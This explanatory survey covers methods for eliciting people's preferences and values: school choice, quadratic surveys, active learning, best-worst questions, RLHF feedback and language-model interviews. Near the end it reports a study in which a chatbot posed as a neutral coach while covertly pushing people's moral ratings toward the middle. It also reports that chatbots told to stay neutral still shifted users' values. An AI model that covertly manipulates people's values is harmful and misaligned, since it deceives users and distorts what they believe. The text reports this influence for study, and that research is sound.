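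Voters also have to guess whether a project will work. *Truth-Revealing Participatory Budgeting* (2026) therefore treats voting partly as a way of pooling information. If 101 voters each have a 60% chance of correctly judging which of two projects is better, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if they all get their information from the same misleading campaign, adding voters won't help.

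People also consider more than their own benefit when they vote. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) argues that simply counting votes can reduce people's judgments about the community to private choices. Its algorithm gives part of the budget to individual voters and part to groups that assess what each project would do for the community. In *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025), participants in a Swiss cultural funding project gave votes and discussion equal weight in the decision, and they often said they valued the combination.

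### Which of these problems come from irrationality?

One way to separate the causes is to imagine that the participants never contradicted themselves or reasoned badly, but had the same information, money and influence as before.

| Problem | Would perfect rationality solve it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A volunteer favours large organisations in some comparisons and small ones in others | Yes | Consistency |
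| A parent lists two schools because of bad advice | Not reliably | Information |
| A mother needs a week-long class to fill in a form | No | Time and support |
| A family can't get to a better school | No | Transport |
| People who eat donated food have no vote on where it goes | No | Power |

Only the first problem is a clear failure of rationality. Choosing a nearby school is rational for a parent with no car. A better choice model could estimate how much this parent cares about distance, but the parent would still have no way to reach a school farther away. Practical constraints and cognitive biases can be hard to separate, because people with little time are also more likely to rely on shortcuts and other people's opinions. Even so, a district that treated every odd-looking ranking as a cognitive bias would spend money on the wrong solutions.

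### Can satisfying preferences stand in the way of justice?

Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, argue that satisfying individual preferences can get in the way of justice when resources are scarce. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Unequal conditions shape both the options people have and the preferences they form. Black pupils may face racism at a high-scoring school, for example, and poorer families may be unable to reach it.
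2. A matching algorithm treats the ideal outcome as the one in which everybody gets their first choice. The economist Zoë Hitzig points out that this is a contestable view of justice rather than a neutral definition of efficiency.
3. In San Francisco, families' first choices are themselves segregated, so schools would remain segregated even if everyone got their first choice.
4. An algorithm that succeeds completely by its own standard can therefore fail to achieve integration or equal access to good education, and it can make that failure look like the result of democratic choice.

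They add that families cannot use a ranking to ask for something that isn't on the list. For example, a council representing African American parents wanted better schools in poor neighbourhoods so that children would not have to leave their communities, but parents could not express this by ranking the existing schools.

The best reply is that the alternatives may be worse. On average, children with priority because of their address enrolled in schools where 45.0% of pupils met the English standard, compared with 31.6% at the schools in their own neighbourhoods. About three quarters of them enrolled outside those neighbourhoods. In an earlier year, 54% of all kindergarten applicants left their local school off their list. Assigning children by address would take away an option that many poorer families evidently used. Officials who override these families' choices also need a reason to think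 they know better what is good for the children.

This reply shows that choice had some value for disadvantaged families, but it doesn't refute the argument. Test scores partly reflect who attends a school, so the difference of 13 points does not prove that the children learned more there. The schools they attended still scored 12 points below those of other children. Robertson and Salehi also do not want to abolish preferences, which they consider a useful signal. They think collecting preferences can build trust when participants have roughly equal power, as they believe was the case in the food donation project.

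Both sides can agree that outcomes depend heavily on the rules applied to people's preferences. In 2014, a researcher showed San Francisco officials simulations in which giving local children priority over children from low-scoring areas made access to good schools less equal, even though families would have ranked schools the same way under either rule. The officials rejected the proposal.

### Letting participants choose the objective

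If the rule that combines preferences matters this much, participants could help choose it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe (2024), in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, propose asking people both how much they value the things being shared out and what the algorithm should try to achieve. In their main example, people may dislike inequality. If u is what someone's own share is worth to them, their overall satisfaction is

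v = u − α × (how far others are ahead) − β × (how far others are behind),

where both gaps are averages over everyone else. Each person reports their own α and β, and the algorithm maximises the sum of v instead of the sum of u.

For example, suppose two pupils, Noor and Sam, share 100 hours of tutoring. An hour is worth 1 to Noor and 0.8 to Sam, and both have α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. An algorithm that maximises the sum of u gives Noor all the hours, for a total of 100. But Noor's v is then 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 80 and Sam's is 0 − 0.3 × 100 = −30, so the sum of v is only 50. The sum of v is highest when Noor gets about 44 hours and Sam gets about 56. Each pupil's share is then worth about 44.4, so nothing is subtracted for inequality and the total is about 88.9.

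The change lowers the result by 11.1 on the original measure and raises it by 38.9 on the measure that includes the pupils' views on inequality. If both pupils cared only a fifth as much about inequality, Noor would still get every hour.

Shirali and colleagues prove that the group's worst-case loss, as a share of the original total, grows at most in proportion to people's aversion to inequality and does not depend on how many people take part. The gain can be many times larger than the loss. But a single person can lose much more than the group does. Noor's share falls by more than half in the example, and the worst individual loss can grow with the number of participants.

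These results are mathematical, and the new algorithm maximises the same preferences that are used to measure the gain, so the gain can never be negative. Whether it counts as an improvement depends on whether those preferences should influence the decision. The α term is the most doubtful. It would take hours away from Noor partly because Sam dislikes being behind, and that dislike could be a sense of injustice or plain envy. People might also exaggerate this dislike to get a larger share.

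Asking about objectives also makes the questions harder. Robertson, Albiston and colleagues warn that this would demand more of participants, and that their answers would conflict, so someone would still have to decide whose view prevails. They suggest that communities first discuss shared goals and that designers then build those goals into the algorithm. For example, a district could offer places at a school to a more balanced group of children while asking families only which schools they prefer. This keeps the form simple but makes the discussion more important, and the parents who had no time for school tours may also have no time for public meetings.

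## Which changes to the interface improve the answers?

A survey becomes more demanding when it asks participants what an algorithm should aim for as well as what they want from it. A better interface might make up for this, but "better" can mean that people finish sooner, repeat their answers when asked again, give answers that predict their other choices, or still endorse the result after thinking it over.

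These goals can conflict. Someone who decides every kidney case by waiting time alone will answer quickly, rarely contradict themselves and be easy to predict. But they may be dismayed to learn that their answers would give a kidney to a patient who would gain three months of life rather than one who would gain thirty years.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) found a conflict between prediction and approval. About 900 people made 20 choices each, either between two films or between two ways of acting in a moral dilemma. After each choice, some of them saw three guesses about their reasons, such as that they love emotional depth in films. One group could keep or delete each guess, and another could change the strength of the preference it described, from "love" down to "prefer to skip". A program then built two profiles of each person, one from the choices alone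 and one that also used the corrections. The table shows how much the corrections improved predictions of choices not used to build the profiles.

| Type of correction | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or delete a guess | +4.5 percentage points | −0.7 |
| Change the strength of a guess | +2.3 | +2.6 |

In all four cases, people preferred the profile that used their corrections and rated its predictions as more accurate. But for films, keeping or deleting guesses did not improve predictions (the −0.7 could easily be chance). The comparison is inexact because the team calculated these figures with settings it tuned afterwards, while people judged profiles made with the original settings.

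People may have approved of these profiles because the profiles repeated what they had just said about themselves. Their approval still has some value, because someone who says they love serious films but keeps choosing comedies may want recommendations that follow what they said. The corrections helped most when people had made only a few choices, so this kind of interface is most promising for short surveys.

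### Sorting options before voting on them

A budget of votes forces people to make trade-offs, but it can exaggerate their priorities. Someone who wants as much influence as possible on the issue they care about most should give it all their points. A quadratic survey discourages this by making each additional vote for the same option more expensive. Casting n votes for or against an option costs n² credits. Here is one way to spend 100 credits on the features in the kidney question:

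| Feature | Votes | Cost in credits | Cost of one more vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 8 for | 64 | 17 |
| Time waited | 5 for | 25 | 11 |
| Dependents | 3 for | 9 | 7 |
| Working hours | 1 for | 1 | 3 |
| Body weight | 1 against | 1 | 3 |

If this respondent spent all 100 credits on years of life, they would buy 10 votes, gaining two on that feature but giving up ten on the others. Because the price of the next vote rises in step with the votes already bought, someone who cares twice as much about one feature as another does best by giving it about twice as many votes. This works only if people understand the prices and keep adjusting their votes until they can't improve them.

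That is a lot of work when the list is long. In 2019, members of the Colorado House used quadratic voting on 107 bills at once. In *Organize, Then Vote*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether sorting the options first helps. They analysed results from 40 people recruited in an American college town, who divided credits among either 6 or 24 social issues, such as medical research and wildlife conservation. Half of the people given each list length saw a plain list. The others first saw the issues one at a time and marked each as "lean positive", "lean neutral" or "lean negative", or skipped it. They then voted on a list grouped by these responses, in which they could drag issues up and down.

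People who sorted the issues first spent 6 to 7 seconds longer on each one, and the survey with 24 issues took them about 12 minutes instead of 7.5. In that survey, people changed their votes about 39 times on average with or without sorting, but those who had sorted moved about 9 fewer places up or down the list for each issue. Part of this reduction is automatic, because sorting had already put similar issues next to each other.

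The interviews are more informative. Nine of the ten people who sorted 24 issues talked about broad effects on society or weighed many issues together, compared with three of the ten who had the plain list. Most of the other seven compared only a few issues at a time. Across both lengths, 11 of the 20 people who sorted felt good about their final answer, compared with 6 of the 20 who had the plain list. Eleven of the 20 with the plain list described settling for a good-enough answer, more than among those who sorted. However, only one researcher, a member of the team, classified these comments.

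Sorting did not clearly make the survey feel easier. With 6 issues, the average workload score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 35 with sorting and 43 with a plain list. With 24 issues, it was 42 with sorting and 35 with the plain list. Each group had ten people, so chance could explain both differences. People with the plain list found 24 issues less demanding than 6, perhaps because some of them stopped trying to weigh everything. If so, a low workload score could be a sign of reduced effort.

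The experiment therefore gives some reason to think that sorting makes people consider long lists more thoroughly. It does not show that their votes were more accurate, because Cheng and colleagues did not compare the votes with other decisions or ask people to vote again later. Sorting also did not make the arithmetic easier. Some people did not know how many votes to start with, and a few copied the four votes from the tutorial's example.

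### Letting a computer choose the next question

Another way to reduce the work is to ask fewer questions. In active learning, a computer uses the answers so far to choose the next question that should reveal the most.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how many years of life one year of waiting is worth to a respondent, and is sure the figure is between 0 and 8. In the first question, the respondent chooses between a patient who would gain 4 more years of life and another who has waited 1 year longer. If the respondent picks the first patient, a year of waiting is worth less than 4 years of life, so the next question replaces the 4 years with 2. Each answer halves the range, and after five answers it is a quarter of a year wide. Questions chosen at random would often cover trade-offs that earlier answers had already settled.

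This efficiency depends on treating every answer as correct. If the true figure is 3 but the respondent gets the first question wrong, the computer will search only between 4 and 8. The respondent can answer every later question correctly and still end up with an estimate just above 4. A Bayesian method reduces this danger by treating the values an answer counts against as unlikely instead of impossible, so later answers can raise their probability again.

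*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, one of them Bayesian. The simulated respondents had known true preferences, and each answered up to 50 comparisons.

| Simulated respondent | Active learning compared with random questions |
|---|---|
| Has fixed weights but makes mistakes, mostly on close calls | The Bayesian method does better, even with many mistakes |
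| Uses slightly different weights for each question | About the same, unless the variation is small |
| Changes their weights once, with 5 features | The Bayesian method often recovers and does better |
| Changes their weights once after 20 or 30 questions, with 10 features | Often the same or worse |
| Uses if-then rules, while the model adds up weights | Little or no gain |
| Considers facts that the survey leaves out | The more facts are missing, the smaller the gain |

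Active learning recovers slowly when a person changes their mind, because its earlier questions were selected to estimate weights that no longer apply. Random questions are less efficient, but they cover a wider range of cases and do not depend on a guess about the person.

Real respondents resemble several rows of this table. People in the kidney studies wavered most on close calls, which favours the Bayesian method. But many also seemed to change their weights between sessions, and some of those interviewed used thresholds. The simulations cannot show which of these behaviours matters most in practice.

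Active learning may also cause some of the mistakes it has to correct for, because it selects pairs where the choice is close. The answers are also harder to reuse, because an algorithm that assumes simple weights will select questions that help estimate those weights but may never include the ones that would reveal a threshold. Keswani and colleagues suggest giving early answers less weight if people are likely to change their minds, and using models that allow features to interact. Researchers could also include some random pairs to test the model on questions that active learning did not select.

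### Asking about more than two options

A best-and-worst question gets more information from each screen. Suppose someone sees four features of a kidney patient and picks years of life as the most important and body weight as the least. These answers rank years of life above the other three features and body weight below the other three, which settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only time waited against dependents. For n options, the two answers settle 2n − 3 pairs, whereas two ordinary comparisons settle two. A common score for each option is the number of times people pick it as best minus the number of times they pick it as worst.

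This saving assumes that the person's ranking is transitive and that they read the whole list. Showing more than two options also brings back the attraction and compromise effects, which a single pair avoids. The answers are still only relative, as in pairwise comparisons.

Larger sets can also reveal divisions that pairwise comparisons hide. *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues, 2026) compares two groups. Suppose each group ranks three policies for allocating kidneys: to whoever has waited longest (A), by lottery (B), or to whoever would gain the most years of life (C). In the first group, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the second, half the people rank the policies A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A.

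| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 50% each | 50% each |
| B against C | 50% each | 50% each |
| A against C | 50% each | 50% each |
| Best of the three | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 50%, B 0%, C 50% |

Pairwise comparisons pooled across people cannot distinguish these groups, no matter how many are collected. A Bradley-Terry model gives all three policies the same score in both groups. With Luce's rule, it then predicts that a third of each group will put the lottery first, although nobody in the second group does. Asking people which policies they consider best and worst would show the split, because everyone in the second group ranks the lottery second and would name it as neither. That shared ranking could make the lottery a good compromise for the second group.

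The difference also affects standard measures of disagreement. The variance of A's rank, which measures how much people differ in where they rank A, is ⅔ in the first group and 1 in the second. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that calculating this variance requires answers about sets of three. They also prove that however large the sets in a survey are, two groups can agree on all of them and still differ on sets with one more option.

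Pairs are enough if the researcher knows something about how people's preferences are structured. Suppose the policies lie on a line, with the lottery in the middle, and everyone likes a policy less the further it is from their favourite. Then the share of people who put the lottery first equals the share who prefer it to C minus the share who prefer A to it. In the second group, this gives 50% − 50% = 0, which is correct.

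Without such knowledge, larger sets require either many people or many comparisons from each person. Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of people like each option best in every set of three that can be made from ten options. There are 120 such sets. The team's formula requires about 1,900 answers per set to estimate every share to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence in all of them together. That means about 230,000 people if each person sees one set and makes two comparisons. If people rank all ten options instead, about 1,900 people are enough, but each has to make more than 20 comparisons. The formula gives a cautious estimate, so smaller samples would often be enough. It also assumes that nobody makes mistakes, which is much less plausible for a ranking of ten options than for a choice among three.

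### Teaching people to answer as the model expects

If a choice model does not match how people answer, researchers can change the model or try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach with a simple computer game. A vehicle loses 1 point for every move, gains 1 for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. People watched pairs of short clips and chose one from each pair, and a program estimated the point values from their choices.

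A clip can be better in two ways. Suppose the vehicle starts 6 moves from the goal. In one clip, it makes three moves away from the goal and picks up a coin. In the other, it makes three moves towards the goal.

| | Coin clip | Goal clip |
|---|---|---|
| Points during the clip | −3 + 1 = −2 | −3 |
| Most points still available afterwards | 50 − 9 = 41 | 50 − 3 = 47 |
| Total | 39 | 44 |

The coin clip is better if only the points in the clip count, but driving towards the goal is the better decision. Many training methods assume that people judge clips by the points in them. If people instead judge the quality of the decisions, the program will misinterpret their answers. The team therefore tried to encourage each way of judging.

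| Change | What people saw or learned | Did answers fit the intended model better? |
|---|---|---|
| Display the number | The points in each clip, or how far it fell short of the best play | Yes, for both models |
| Train people | How to calculate one of these numbers and use it to choose | Yes, for both models |
| Reword the question | "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" | Slightly, and clearly only for immediate outcomes |

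Displaying the number is only a demonstration, because the researcher must already know the point values that the answers are supposed to reveal. The experiments on training and wording are more realistic but small, with nine or ten people in each group.

Answers that fit the model better did not always produce a better result. After people learned to judge clips by the points in them, their answers fitted that model closely, but the program learned to play less well from them than from untrained people's answers. In a version of the game with random teleports, rewording the question to "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a different model from the one the team intended.

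The team also trained people in the delivery game and then tested them in a space game with different point values. Those who had learned to judge clips by their points kept doing so. Those who had learned to judge decisions gave answers that fitted the intended model no better than those of untrained people. The team suspects that the calculation tired them, and these participants reported more trouble concentrating. Untrained people also already judged clips largely by the quality of the decisions, so training had less room to make a difference.

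In the game, the researchers told people what everything was worth, so training could change only how they reported those values. A kidney survey does not separate people's values from how they report them. Someone who uses waiting time only to break ties could learn to give each feature points and add them up. Their answers would then fit a standard model better but no longer reflect the rule they believe in. Rewording a question is easier to defend when it clarifies which judgment the researcher wants. People interviewed about kidney allocation tended to confuse how they would decide with how a hospital should decide, and a precise question could help them keep the two apart.

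### Helping people work out a view

If people construct many of their preferences while answering, another approach is to help them construct these preferences well. In 1993, Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed this for decisions about the environment, as an alternative to asking for a single overall price. They compared the researcher to an architect who helps build a defensible value, as opposed to an archaeologist who digs up one that already exists. Their method comes from decision analysis and works roughly as follows:

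1. People affected by the decision list what matters to them, while experts supply the facts about what each option would do.
2. They judge each kind of effect separately, such as how much better it is to save 200 birds than 100.
3. They say how much of one good thing they would give up for another, and revise answers that conflict.
4. An analyst combines the judgments into an overall value, and converts it into money only if the decision requires a sum.

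Each of these judgments is easier than naming a price for a whole lake, and people can see which of them affects the result. Writing a rule similarly helped one volunteer at the Pittsburgh food charity decide that an organisation's size should not matter. But the process takes time and skilled staff, so few people can take part, and whoever runs it may influence what they conclude.

Interviews by language models might make this kind of help cheaper. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), a model asked people questions about a task, such as recommending articles to read, and then predicted their decisions. In 6 of 10 comparisons, these predictions were better than those based on instructions people wrote themselves, and people found answering the questions no more demanding than writing instructions. For moral decisions, the model predicted better after asking questions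 than with no information about the person, but the experiment had too few participants to show whether questions also worked better than written instructions.

More recent results on moral decisions are discouraging. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), a language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. It asked ten open questions about their lives, then three to five follow-up questions based on their answers. The participants also responded to 25 dilemmas, such as how to divide money or whether to sacrifice one person to save others. A second model then tried to predict their responses to the dilemmas.

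| Basis for the prediction | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most common answer among the other participants | 40.7% |
| Model with no information about the person | 39.2% |
| Model with the ten main answers | 39.5% |
| Model with the full interview | 40.0% |
| Model with a summary of the interview | 38.8% |

The interview made no reliable difference, and the data rule out an improvement of more than about three percentage points. Among the 26 people who also answered four standard follow-up questions, personalised follow-ups were no more useful than the standard ones (40.2% against 39.4%). Su and colleagues also cite a preregistered experiment on marketing questions in which adaptive interviews predicted people's ratings no better than a fixed questionnaire.

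The interviewer's questions seem to be the main problem. Another language model examined the wrong predictions and, in 85% of cases, found nothing in the interview that would have distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. The same interviews did help a model guess people's personality types, but someone can describe themselves as loyal and honest without revealing what they would do when a friend asks them to lie. Wojtowicz and colleagues' corrections may have improved predictions about moral dilemmas because they concerned the reasons for particular choices. This suggests using conversation to discuss specific trade-offs rather than replacing questions about them with a life story.

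People are not always convinced by a model's account of their values. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants compared two charts of their values, one from a standard questionnaire and one from their conversations with a chatbot, without knowing which was which. Three quarters thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. The chatbot's chart was weak on values that had never come up in conversation. But some participants had misread questions in the questionnaire, and a conversation could help correct those misreadings.

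### Can an interface manufacture consistency?

An interface that helps people reach consistent answers may also have supplied those answers. In the experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the prices people gave were orderly even though an arbitrary number had influenced them. Likewise, if people learn to answer by adding up points, their answers will fit a model that adds up points, whatever they believed before. Repeating the questions would not reveal either influence.

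A conversation can influence people in this way even if nobody intends it. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The others read a fixed text of considerations written by the same models. Immediately afterwards, those who had talked to a chatbot gave more priority to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to concern for others and social order. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect, and had almost disappeared by the next task.

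These chatbots helped people give advice, so the effect could be larger or smaller in an interview about values. But all three shifted people in a similar direction, so a researcher who repeated an interview with another company's model might mistake matching results for confirmation.

Deliberate influence is a greater danger. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) used a chatbot that posed as a neutral coach while trying to change people's ratings of how immoral an action was. It was instructed to raise ratings below 5 on a scale from 1 to 9 and lower ratings above 5, using questions and comparisons without judging the person. An interviewer that worked this way would push people towards the middle of the scale and make a divided public appear to agree.

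Plain questions influence people too, so the objection is not a reason to prefer them. One participant in Cheng's experiment said an issue would automatically have got much more support if it had been first on the plain list. If people will construct an answer either way, a format that makes them consider every issue has an advantage over one that favours whichever issue they see first.

Researchers can test for manufactured consistency by randomly assigning people to two different kinds of help, then asking everyone the same plain question a week or two later. If the groups still give different answers, at least one kind of help has changed people's views. If the groups agree, and their answers also fit decisions they make elsewhere, the interface is less likely to have produced the result. Without the delay, researchers would have mistaken the temporary shift that Rahman and colleagues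 found for a settled value.

### How the formats compare

The right format depends on what the researcher needs to learn and how much effort respondents can reasonably give.

| Format | Effort required | What it captures | Known distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | Low, with one answer per option | A level for each option | People use the scale differently, and many options tie |
| Ranking | Rises quickly with the length of the list | Order, including second choices | Gives no distances, and early mistakes can misplace options |
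| Forced choice between two options | Low per question, but needs many questions | Which way a person leans | Makes slight leanings look like firm values and favours the most prominent feature |
| Comparison with "cannot decide" | Similar to a forced choice | Leanings, and where they run out | People may use the extra answer for different reasons, or to avoid thinking |
| Best-and-worst choice | Moderate, since people must read the whole set | The top and bottom of each set | Other options in the set can change the choice |
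| Price | High | A trade-off in money | Starting numbers affect it, and quantities may hardly matter |
| Fixed budget of points | Moderate to high | Relative priorities | People lose track of their own allocation or put everything on one option |
| Quadratic survey | High, especially with a long list | Strength of support and opposition | People struggle with the arithmetic and may copy example votes |
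| Guided construction | Very high | Trade-offs and reasons that people have examined | The organisers may suggest a view, and few people can take part |
| Interview by a language model | Minutes to an hour | Character and reasons in a person's own words | May miss how people make specific choices, and the conversation may shift their answers |
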